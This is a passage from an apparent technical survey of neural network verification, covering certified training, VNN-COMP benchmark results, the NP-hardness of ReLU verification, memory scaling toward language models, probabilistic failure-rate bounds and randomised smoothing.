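The second digit classifier in the table suggests a different remedy, which is to leave the limits as they are and train networks for which they are tight. This is certified training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. Certified training adds a loss for the worst case that a verifier can't exclude. For each training image, Gowal and colleagues run IBP over all images within a radius ε. They take the lowest possible score for the correct class y and the highest possible score for every other class, and call this list ŝ. With s for the ordinary scores and ℓ for the usual classification loss, the network trains on

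L = κ ℓ(s, y) + (1 − κ) ℓ(ŝ, y).

If y still has the highest score in ŝ, IBP has proved that the network is robust around that image. Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, and then gradually lowers κ and raises ε. Without this schedule the intervals are too wide at first and training becomes unstable.

Intervals are the loosest bounds described here, but the leading methods of certified training for ReLU networks rely on them because they are quick enough to compute at every training step and the network adapts to them. In the two-ReLU network, the intervals were too wide because x₂ enters h₁ with a plus sign and h₂ with a minus sign. A network can learn weights that avoid such cancellations, and then its intervals are nearly exact. Avoiding them also restricts the functions the network can compute, which is probably partly why it becomes less accurate.

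Newer methods try to recover some of the accuracy by training on a less strict loss. The loss on an attacked image is never higher than the true worst-case loss, and the IBP loss is never lower, so MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the two. SABR computes interval bounds over only a small box around an attacked image. Neither method's loss is a sound bound on the worst case, but certification is still sound because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

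Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP, with α,β-CROWN running for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. A radius of 2/255 lets each colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, change by up to 2. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proved that no change within the radius alters the classification.

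| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

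Ordinary training easily gets above 90% on CIFAR-10, so certification comes with a considerable loss of accuracy even at the smaller radius. At the larger radius, the network misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered images. In all, 2,994 of the 60,000 properties remained undecided. The undecided cases also make certified accuracy hard to compare. At radius 2/255, the true robust accuracy of the first network lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, depending on its 658 undecided cases. For the wide network, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%, so it may well be more robust than the first despite its lower certified accuracy.

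More time per image would probably settle few of these cases. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cut the time limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 when checking MTL-IBP networks at radius 2/255. The total time fell from 1,311 hours to 208, but the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy did not change.

Kaulen and colleagues also found that progress at larger radii has stalled. With careful tuning, plain IBP from 2018 still gives some of the best trade-offs at radius 8/255. At that radius, Gowal and colleagues' network had a certified accuracy of 32.04%, about three and a half points below the best in the table. Published figures also tend to overstate how well the methods perform, because researchers commonly tune their training settings on the same test images that they report results for. When Kaulen and colleagues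 tuned on separate images, the results were worse in every comparison.

Progress at smaller radii is still steady, and some of it comes from training a certifiable network to imitate a teacher that resists attacks but can't itself be certified. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports gains on one benchmark of 1.76 percentage points in standard accuracy and 0.92 in certified accuracy, and describes gains of this size as in line with the best in the area. In a controlled comparison, a later variant from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) had certified accuracy 3.52 points higher on average than the earlier method, but standard accuracy 1.69 points lower.

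Bound propagation without splitting varies a lot in how much it can prove, even on networks trained for it. One set of problems in the 2026 competition used small classifiers, two thirds of them trained to be easier to verify. SuperSimple proved 21 properties in that set, and the best verifiers proved 25. Another set drew 60 problems from the six networks in the table, deliberately including many that α,β-CROWN had taken more than 100 seconds to solve or had failed to solve. α,β-CROWN proved 27 of those 60, and SuperSimple proved none.

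## How the cost of verification grows with the network and the region

A complete verifier's running time can double with each ReLU it has to split. Better bounds and splitting rules postpone this growth but probably can't remove it, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper.

### How a logical formula becomes a network

NP is a class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether a counterexample exists, and the evidence is its on/off pattern, which lets linear programming find the counterexample quickly. Every problem in NP can be translated into any NP-complete problem without growing much, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Computer scientists have identified thousands of NP-complete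 problems and know of no fast method for any of them.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the proof for ReLU networks translates 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into verification. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or".

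The annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe has a benchmark, SAT ReLU, that Edoardo Manino built from random formulas of this kind. He knows in advance which of them can be satisfied, so a wrong verdict exposes a bug in the verifier. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, c + 2v ReLUs in one hidden layer, and two outputs. A construction of that size is easiest to follow with two variables and shorter clauses:

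(A or B) and (A or not B) and (not A or B) and (not A or not B).

No choice of values satisfies all four clauses. Let the inputs a and b lie between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Each clause gets a ReLU whose input is 1 minus the number of its parts that are true. For "A or B" this is 1 − a − b, and for "A or not B" it is 1 − a − (1 − b), or b − a. The ReLU outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output of the network is

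y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1),

which reaches 1 only if all four ReLUs are zero. At each corner of the square, exactly one clause is false and y₁ is 0. But a and b can also be fractions. At a = b = ½ all four ReLUs are zero and y₁ is 1, as though half-true variables had satisfied the formula. The second output rules this out:

y₂ = ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(2b − 1).

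The first two terms give the distance from a to the nearer of 0 and 1, and the last two do the same for b. So y₂ is zero only when each input is 0 or 1. This means the formula can be satisfied exactly when some point in the square has y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, which is what the verifier is asked to determine. The same construction, with three parts in each clause, turns any 3-SAT formula into a verification problem of about the same size.

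A verifier that was fast on every network could be used to solve 3-SAT quickly, so there probably isn't one. A single point is enough to prove that a counterexample exists, but some true properties probably have no short proof. If every true property had one, NP would equal coNP, contrary to a long-standing conjecture in complexity theory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe verification as at least as hard when smooth functions replace the ReLUs.

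NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't determine how hard a particular trained network is to verify. Even 3-SAT has many easy cases. A formula with few clauses is usually easy to satisfy, and one with very many can usually be shown quickly to be unsatisfiable. Complete verifiers now settle every ACAS Xu question, even though those networks have 2^300 on/off patterns. But as far as anyone knows, NP-completeness rules out a guarantee in advance that the next network will be as easy to verify. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites this hardness to explain why verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete.

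### What makes a question expensive

A verifier needs to split a ReLU only if its input can be both positive and negative somewhere in the region. If the region is a single point, no ReLU needs splitting, and verification amounts to running the network once. In the two-ReLU network, let x₁ lie between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4. Then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both at least 0.1, so both ReLUs are always on and z is exactly 2x₁. This smaller region has only one of the network's four patterns.

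*SART* (2026) attributes the rapid growth in the number of branches during complete verification to the undecided ReLUs, which researchers call unstable. Its method rewrites the mixed-integer encoding so that each solver run needs fewer 0-or-1 variables. This cut verification time by 34% to 58% compared with MIPVerify, an established mixed-integer verifier.

It is also possible to add unstable ReLUs without changing what a network computes. Suppose the input a of some ReLU always lies between 1 and 3, so that the ReLU is always on and simply outputs a. We can replace it with

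2 + ReLU(a − 2) − ReLU(2 − a),

which also equals a, but both of the new ReLUs can switch. A competition benchmark called Relusplitter does this kind of thing deliberately. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen take networks from older benchmarks, ACAS Xu among them, destabilise some of their neurons and pose the same question again. The function and the right answer stay the same, and the proof gets harder.

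So the number of parameters (weights and biases) is a poor guide to cost, as a few of the competition's benchmarks show.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU, stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| ViT, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
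| TLL, two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 |
| cGAN, image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 |

The largest TLL network has nearly a thousand times as many parameters as either vision transformer, but most of its weights are zero because its designer stacked several separate computations into one ordinary network that general verifiers could process. It also has only two inputs, so a verifier can split the input region instead of the ReLUs. Cutting each input's range into ten pieces gives 100 boxes for two inputs and 100,000 for five. For 3,072 inputs it gives 10^3,072, which makes the approach impractical unless a few inputs matter far more than the rest.

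When there are few inputs, how fast each bound is computed matters most. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests this on the 80 drone-controller questions, using one splitting procedure with two different programs for computing the bounds. Each time it receives a new box, an ordinary program repeats work that depends only on the network's layout. The paper's system, Scepter, generates code for the network once and reuses it for every box. Scepter let the splitting procedure prove properties it had left unresolved with the ordinary program.

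### One pixel, or all of them

The competition includes 18 questions about one network, the image classifier VGG16. They range in size from changes to a single pixel to changes in all 150,528 colour values of an image.

VGG16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs. Its first layer has 64 ReLUs for each 3 × 3-pixel window of the image. A single pixel falls inside up to nine windows, so changing it can affect at most 576 of the 3.2 million ReLUs in that layer. The affected area widens from layer to layer, but one pixel can reach only about 3% of the ReLUs in the whole network. The others keep the values they have on the original image, so a verifier can treat them as constants. Many of the ReLUs the pixel can reach won't switch between active and inactive either. If all 150,528 input values may change, every ReLU depends on the input region, and the number that can switch rises with the size of the change.

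Some regions are large because they consist of many pieces. If an attacker may change any five pixels of a 28 × 28 digit by any amount, there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose them, and each choice gives its own continuous region. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that avoids checking these regions one by one. Earlier verifiers covered the choices with larger sets of pixels. For instance, proving that no change to a given set of twenty pixels matters settles all 15,504 choices of five within it. FocusBranch can also fix one changed pixel and bound the effect of changing any four others. If that bound is tight enough for each of the 784 pixels, the proof takes 784 steps. Where it isn't, the program fixes a second pixel, and so on. On small, fully connected classifiers, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate cases with five changed pixels, in 75 seconds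 on average, while the strongest earlier verifier verified 42.5%.

### Small transformers

The two vision transformers are difficult to verify even though they have about a two-thousandth of VGG16's parameters and their region allows each colour value to change by only 1/255 of its range. The difficulty comes from attention, the step that combines information from different parts of the input, because it multiplies numbers that all depend on the input.

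Linear bounds fit products poorly. If x and y both range from −1 to 1, the product xy is 1 at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), so any linear upper bound must be at least 1 at both points and therefore also at their midpoint, (0, 0), where the true product is 0. Splitting both ranges in half cuts this error to a quarter. But a ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split and a product never does, so branch and bound is no longer certain to finish when a network contains products.

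The α,β-CROWN team, who proposed this benchmark, shrank the transformers to two and three layers with three attention heads each (a head is one copy of the attention step). They also replaced the usual normalisation step, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with one that is linear after training. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

### What the competition's totals mean

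The regular track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The bare-bones SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples (1,007) but only 27% as many proofs (544). Most of the progress since the simple methods has therefore been in finding proofs, which are necessary to support a claim about rare failures.

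The 94% depends heavily on which questions were included. Nearly a third of them, 1,080, came from one benchmark, safeNLP, which uses sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. Only 18 came from VGG16, so a verifier that failed on all of those would lose about half a percentage point.

A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and teams presumably prefer problems that their programs can read. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, which contain about 30% of the questions. This overlap between proposers and competitors makes the percentage harder to interpret, though it doesn't make the proofs less valid.

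The proposers also filter their questions. For the vision transformers, the α,β-CROWN team kept only images on which a strong attack failed and which a simple CROWN-like method could not easily verify, then drew 100 at random for each network. For CIFAR-100, they removed the questions that were easy to verify but kept some with known counterexamples, which made up about 18% of the total. Other proposers set out to make their questions hard, as with Relusplitter and the networks from certified training on which α,β-CROWN had often run out of time.

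The results also depend on time limits, which each proposer sets, normally within a total of six hours per benchmark, so more questions mean less time for each. A safeNLP question gets 20 seconds, a CIFAR-100 question 100 seconds and a VGG16 question 20 minutes on average. The average over the whole regular track is about 141 seconds. A longer run might settle some of the 209 questions that α,β-CROWN left open, and someone who wanted to certify a real aircraft system could let the verifier run for days.

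Comparing percentages from different years is also risky because the set of benchmarks changes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 regular benchmarks and nine in the extended track, which takes those with fewer votes. In 2026 there were 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

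### When the proof doesn't fit in memory

A verifier can also run out of memory before it runs out of time. The fast verifiers run on graphics processors, and the competition offers at most 24 gigabytes of memory on one processor. CROWN bounds each neuron with linear functions of the inputs, so it needs a coefficient for every pair of neuron and input. For the first layer of VGG16 alone, with all 150,528 input values free to change, a full table of coefficients would have about 480 billion entries and need 1.9 terabytes. Verifiers avoid storing the full table by skipping zeros and handling neurons in batches, but neurons deeper in the network depend on much of the image, so there are fewer zeros to skip.

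Vorobyov and Ilyushin used two techniques from the training of large models to spread this load over several processors. One of them, tensor parallelism, divides both the weights and the tables of coefficients. On a network with 4,096 inputs and a hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, two processors needed 13.5 gigabytes of memory each, compared with 26.8 for a single processor. In deeper networks, their version falls back on intervals, which makes the limits much looser.

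Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) divides only the weights. Each processor stores its share, collects the complete weights of one layer when it needs them, and discards them afterwards. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. The saving is smaller, as a rough formula shows. Let the network have d layers of width h, let C be the number of coefficient tables in memory at once, and let P be the number of processors. Then

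memory on one processor ≈ (d + C)h²,

memory per processor with FSDP ≈ (d/P + 1 + C)h².

With d = 4 and C = 4, two processors save an eighth of the memory. Even an unlimited number would save only three eighths, because every processor still holds all the coefficient tables. In practice, two processors reduced peak memory on wide networks by 34% to 39%, more than the formula predicts.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin used FSDP to complete a proof for the larger of the competition's CIFAR-100 networks. They found that once branch and bound began, α-CROWN's adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights. Dividing the weights, as FSDP does, doesn't reduce the memory the slopes use.

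### Cutting the network into pieces

Another way to save memory is to verify one part of the network at a time. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a framework that does this by breaking a problem into smaller ones and passing each to an existing verifier.

For example, we can split the two-ReLU network after h₁ and h₂ and choose a set S of pairs (h₁, h₂). One proof shows that every input in the region gives a pair in S, and another shows that z stays below 2.5 for every pair in S. Together they prove the property, although each covers only part of the network. Whether both proofs succeed depends on S. If S contains every pair with both values between 0 and 2, the first proof succeeds but the second fails, because S includes (2, 2), for which z would be 4. If we also require h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, both succeed.

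CoVeNN searches for a suitable set S by repeated refinement. In a wide network, S has to describe thousands of values at once. A loose description loses the relationships between them, much as intervals do, and a precise one may be as hard to find as the original proof. The method reduces the memory each step needs, but the whole problem is still NP-complete.

Duong and colleagues say that verifiers can currently handle only small networks, such as VGG, and warn that networks are growing faster than GPU memory.

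### Up to language models

Several attempts to verify language models use zonotopes, which are shapes that record how values depend on shared quantities. A zonotope has a centre and a list of directions, and contains every point you can reach from the centre by moving along each direction by a factor between −1 and 1. For the two-ReLU network, the inputs of h₁ and h₂ form a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and directions (1, 1) for x₁ and (1, −1) for x₂. The zonotope gives their sum as exactly 2x₁, whereas intervals would give a range twice as wide. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* explains that linear layers transform a zonotope exactly, while each nonlinear layer must be approximated, with an allowance for the error. These allowances usually become new directions, so the description grows with the network.

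*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies such a method to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into 768 numbers, and the region consists of small changes to these numbers around a given text. The property to be verified is that the most likely next token stays the same. Tracking all 50,257 possible tokens precisely would take too much computation, so the method tracks only a few leading candidates precisely and uses a cruder bound for the rest. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 samples.

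These certificates aren't quite proofs, because they rely on a safety factor found by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the samples. With the more cautious factor of 2, it made no false certifications in tests on 150 texts, 100 of them run on a much smaller model. By the 3/n rule, 150 clean tests can only rule out an error rate above about 2%. *ZonoGPT* (2026), by Duong, Le and Nguyen, works towards a family of shapes for verifying larger GPT models.

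GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion. Kimi K2 has about 7,000 times as many parameters as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the competition's vision transformers. Storing a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes 2 terabytes, not including the memory a verifier needs to compute bounds.

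The inputs have grown as well. GPT-2 takes up to 1,024 tokens, or 786,432 numbers, about five times as many as VGG16. Kimi K2 takes up to 128,000 tokens of 7,168 numbers each, or more than 900 million numbers, and its attention layers multiply quantities that depend on all of them.

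## Proving that failures are rare when they are not absent

A single counterexample refutes the claim that a network never fails, and most verifiers stop once they find one. The competition scoring that Ladner and colleagues describe recognises only "holds" and "violated", so a network that fails on one input in a billion gets the same verdict as one that fails on half of its inputs.

Quantitative verification, also called probabilistic verification, tells these cases apart. Besides the region X and the condition ψ, it needs a probability distribution over the inputs. The failure probability is

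p = P(f(x) violates ψ), with x drawn from that distribution,

and the verifier has to prove a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u, so that ℓ ≤ p ≤ u. A claim that failures are rare depends on u. An ordinary proof gives u = 0 for every distribution on X at once.

### Adding up boxes

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute these limits by cutting the region into boxes. Their program starts with the whole region as one undecided box, so ℓ = 0 and u = 1. In each round it takes the undecided boxes with the highest probability and bounds the output on each, usually with CROWN. If every input in a box satisfies ψ, the box is safe. If every input violates ψ, it is unsafe. Otherwise the program cuts the box in two along one input and returns both halves to the pile. At any moment,

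ℓ = P(unsafe boxes), u = 1 − P(safe boxes),

and the gap between them is the probability of the undecided boxes. Boxes are convenient because, when the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its sides. Anyone can stop the program at any time and still have valid limits. Boetius and colleagues prove that the limits converge to p, as long as outputs exactly on the threshold have probability zero.

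Take the two-ReLU network again, with inputs uniform on the square and a failure wherever z exceeds 1.999999. A ReLU's output is never below its input, so z ≥ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. In the four on/off cases, z is 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 0, and none of these exceeds x₁ + 1 on the square. So

2x₁ ≤ z ≤ x₁ + 1.

We can cut the square at x₁ = 0.999999. To the left of the cut, z is at most 1.999999, so that box is safe. The strip to the right takes up 0.000001 of a width of 2, which gives u = 5 × 10^-7. This one cut proves that the failure rate is at most five in ten million. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need six million draws without a failure to support the same claim. Since the true rate is about 2.5 × 10^-7, the chance of that happening is only 22%.

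A second cut, at x₁ = 0.9999995, gives the lower limit ℓ = 2.5 × 10^-7, because every input to its right has z above 1.999999. In the strip between the two cuts, both ReLUs are on wherever x₂ lies between −0.999999 and 0.999999, so z = 2x₁ there and the network is safe. Two more cuts separate this safe part from the rest of the strip, leaving only two tiny boxes at the corners undecided, with a total probability of 2.5 × 10^-13.

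We chose those cuts knowing the answer. A program that always halves the right-hand box, and uses a complete verifier to settle the left-hand one, needs twenty cuts to bring u just below one in a million. But each cut halves u until the box gets close to the failures, while a tester has to double the number of draws to halve the bound. Cutting has the same advantage for the braking network. If we cut each of its thirty readings at ½, each cut splits off a box in which one reading is below ½, so the brakes work there. The final box contains only failures, so thirty cuts give p = 2^-30 exactly.

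Both examples are easy cases for the method, because the edge of the failing region runs almost entirely parallel to the axes and boxes fit it well. If the edge instead runs at an angle across d inputs, about 1/w^(d−1) boxes of width w touch it. Each has a volume of w^d, so the undecided volume is roughly proportional to w. Halving that volume takes 2^(d−1) times as many boxes, which is twice as many for two inputs, 16 times for five and 256 times for nine.

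### Counting is harder than finding

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) studies the exact version of the problem, counting the inputs that violate a property. It treats the inputs as points on a fine grid so that there are finitely many to count. The violation rate is the share of these points that violate the property.

Their exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether any input in a box violates the property and whether any input satisfies it. If no input violates the property, the whole box counts as safe. If no input satisfies it, the whole box counts as failing. If the box contains both kinds of input, the method halves it and repeats the checks on each half. In their example, a small network has two inputs between 0 and 1, given to two decimal places. Of the 10,201 possible input pairs, 8,951 (87.7%) fail.

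Marzari and colleagues prove that counting a network's counterexamples is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem of counting the solutions to an NP problem. A logical formula can be translated into a network so that each choice of true and false values that satisfies the formula becomes exactly one counterexample. Anyone who could count counterexamples quickly could therefore also count the formula's solutions. Counting solutions is #P-complete even for formulas whose clauses each have only two parts, although a computer can quickly find a solution to such a formula or show that none exists.

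CountingProVe is an approximate method. It samples some failing inputs, cuts the box at their median so that each side holds about half of the failures, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count. After s cuts, it multiplies the violation rate in the remaining box by about 2^s, adjusts for the box's smaller size, and reduces the result by a safety factor. The smallest result from several runs is, with a stated probability, a lower limit on the violation rate in the original box. A safety claim requires an upper limit, so one would have to count the safe inputs in the same way.

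### How small a probability anyone has bounded

Assuming uniformly distributed inputs, Boetius and colleagues measured the fraction of the input region that violates the ACAS Xu property for which Reluplex found nearly all its counterexamples. A later counting program by Marzari and others computed the exact rates.

| Network | Exact rate, and time to compute it | Limits after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour |
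|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43%, 8 h 46 min | 0.17%–2.92% | 0.61%–2.26% | 1.12%–1.75% |
| 4,9 | 0.15%, 12 h 21 min | 0.00%–3.31% | 0.00%–1.55% | 0.08%–0.29% |
| 5,8 | 2.20%, 4 h 35 min | 0.90%–4.13% | 1.55%–3.10% | 1.97%–2.57% |

Boetius and colleagues used a ten-year-old processor without a graphics card, so newer hardware would do better. But sampling is hard to beat at these rates. Testing network 4,9 on a hundred thousand random inputs takes about a second and would typically put the failure rate below about 0.19% with 99.9% confidence. The proof took an hour to reach a bound of 0.29%, though that bound is certain. Extending the computation from one minute to one hour narrowed the gap between the proven bounds for that network about sevenfold, roughly what a tester gains from sixty times as many samples.

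The limits on the probability of failure are looser for larger regions. For the one real defect that Katz and colleagues found, they were 0% and 15.23% after an hour. The program still hadn't proved any box unsafe, although a counterexample exists. For another of the original ten properties, the upper limit was 30.45%. In small regions, where only two of the five inputs varied, by at most 5% of their range, Boetius and colleagues bounded the probability of each piece of advice to within 0.1 percentage points in 21 seconds on average.

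The number of inputs seems to affect verification time more than the number of neurons. Using census data, Boetius and colleagues checked whether networks predicted a high income about as often for women as for men. Their program took 22 minutes with seven input variables, which have 31 million possible combinations, and found no answer within an hour with eight, which have 2.4 billion. Widening a four-variable network from ten neurons to 10,000 hardly affected the time, but the wide networks were no more accurate, so they may not have computed anything more complicated.

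In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use sampling to choose better places to cut the input region. Their program samples inputs, keeps mostly those whose outputs lie near the threshold, and fits a regression tree, which divides the region into boxes whose points have similar outputs. CROWN then checks each box, so an unlucky sample can slow the program but can't make its result unsound. With Gaussian inputs, the program left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided on nine ACAS Xu networks and took under seven minutes for each, while plain halving ran out of time after two hours. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and only 100 ReLUs, it left between 8% and 65% undecided.

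Li and colleagues stop splitting a box once its probability is below 10^-5, or 10^-3 for the rocket. This saves computation and is reasonable for estimating p to within a few percent. But every undecided box counts towards u, and thousands of them together keep u far above one in a billion.

In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) split on ReLUs, as most ordinary verifiers do, instead of on inputs. The resulting regions have slanted sides and follow the network's behaviour much better than boxes do, but their probabilities are hard to calculate, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate them by sampling. They report a confidence above 99.99% for nearly all their results. The method scales to image classifiers with 3,072 inputs. Within two minutes per problem, one version of their program settled every problem for a fully connected CIFAR-10 classifier with ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. For the largest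 convolutional classifier, the better version settled a third of the problems. Splitting the inputs into boxes still worked better on ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. There, the program of Boetius and colleagues settled 92% of the problems, and Wang and Tsiotras's settled about 48%.

The claim in all these problems was only that a classification stays the same under random noise at least 95% of the time. Drawing 180 samples without a failure would support that claim at the same confidence, since 0.95^180 is just under 0.0001. The more elaborate method is useful when the true rate is close to the threshold, but no results yet show how well it handles rare failures.

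A verifier can also use sampling internally. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses it to estimate narrower ranges for neurons' values than bound propagation can prove. The resulting bounds settle some competition problems that formal verifiers left open, but they hold only at a stated confidence level.

Except in regions where a program proved there were no failures, the lowest upper limits in these experiments are around a tenth of a percent, about a million times higher than the aviation target of 10^-9. The two-ReLU example suggests that much lower limits are possible in principle for networks with few inputs, and that the obstacle is the number of boxes along the edge of the failing region. Nobody in these experiments tried to isolate a very small failing region.

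### Letting the noise vote

A different response to occasional failures is to change the classifier so that they rarely decide its answer. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, runs the original classifier f on every noisy copy and takes a vote. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c),

where the noise ε has standard deviation σ in each input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far x can move before the vote may change.

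Suppose f puts a share p_A of the noisy copies in class A, and p_A is above one half. In the worst case, the edge of class A is a flat plane and x moves straight towards it. If the plane is t standard deviations away, then p_A = Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. After x has moved a distance r, the share is Φ(t − r/σ), which stays above one half until r = σt. The certified radius is therefore

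R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Here distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from n noisy copies. If all n fall in class A, the program can state with confidence 1 − α that p_A is at least α^(1/n). This is the one-sided form of the Clopper-Pearson limit that Nazeri and colleagues apply to language models' answers. α is the chance that unlucky sampling produces a wrong certificate. The formula gives these radii:

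| Noisy copies, all in agreement | α | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^-3 | 3.81σ |
| 100,000 | 10^-9 | 3.53σ |
| 300,000 | 10^-9 | 3.81σ |
| 24 million | 10^-3 | 5σ |
| 7 billion | 10^-3 | 6σ |

Reducing α from 10^-3 to 10^-9 shrinks the radius by 7%, or takes three times as many samples if the radius is to stay the same. The effect is small because α^(1/n) ≈ 1 − ln(1/α)/n, and making α a million times smaller only triples the logarithm. Certifying a large radius is harder. A radius of 6σ requires showing that noise changes the class less than about once in a billion draws, which is the same difficulty that testing has with rare failures.

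A larger σ would also increase the radius, but it adds more noise to the input, which lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images as correctly classified at a radius of 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. If an attacker spreads a change of that size evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical input image, each value moves by about a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Even so, no other certified defence was feasible on ImageNet at the time. Smoothing only requires running the network, so undecided ReLUs and loose bounds don't affect it.

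*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions of the method that train on attacked images, choose σ to maximise the radius, or certify regions that are wider in some directions than others. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) uses a second noise distribution to tighten the certificate. The overview also mentions several negative results about what smoothing can achieve.

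For rare failures, the certificate's main limitation is that it covers g, not f. Suppose f is right everywhere except in a slice of inputs one millionth of σ wide. Noise almost never lands in the slice, so g gives the right answer even there, and 100,000 noisy copies of an input will usually all agree. The certificate is correct for g over a region that includes inputs where f fails, so it doesn't help someone who deploys f. Deploying g brings the benefit of the vote but requires running the network many times for every input, and the sampled vote can still be wrong.

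A certificate also shows only that the predicted class stays the same, and that class may be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius over which the classifier is certified to give the same wrong answer.

### When the assumed distribution is wrong

Like a failure rate measured by testing, the limit u applies only to the assumed distribution. For the two-ReLU network with uniform inputs, p is 2.5 × 10^-7. If x₁ instead comes from a sensor that sticks at its maximum, 1, in 1% of uses, the failure rate rises to about 1%, because z is 2 and the network fails whenever x₁ = 1. That is 40,000 times the figure that the four cuts established, although the proof is still correct for uniform inputs.

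If no set of inputs is more than k times as likely in use as under the assumed distribution, the real failure probability is at most kp. A proof of 10^-12 would therefore leave a good deal of room for error in the distribution. But no k covers the stuck sensor, because a uniform distribution gives the exact value 1 a probability of zero. Alternatively, if the two distributions never differ by more than δ in the probability they give to any set of inputs, the real failure probability is at most p + δ. To keep this limit near 10^-9, δ must be that small too, and checking this from data alone would again take billions of observations.

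The assumption is weakest in the tails. Under a Gaussian distribution, about one reading in a billion is more than six standard deviations above the mean. Under Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, about three in 10,000 are. The two curves look similar in the middle, where nearly all the data are.

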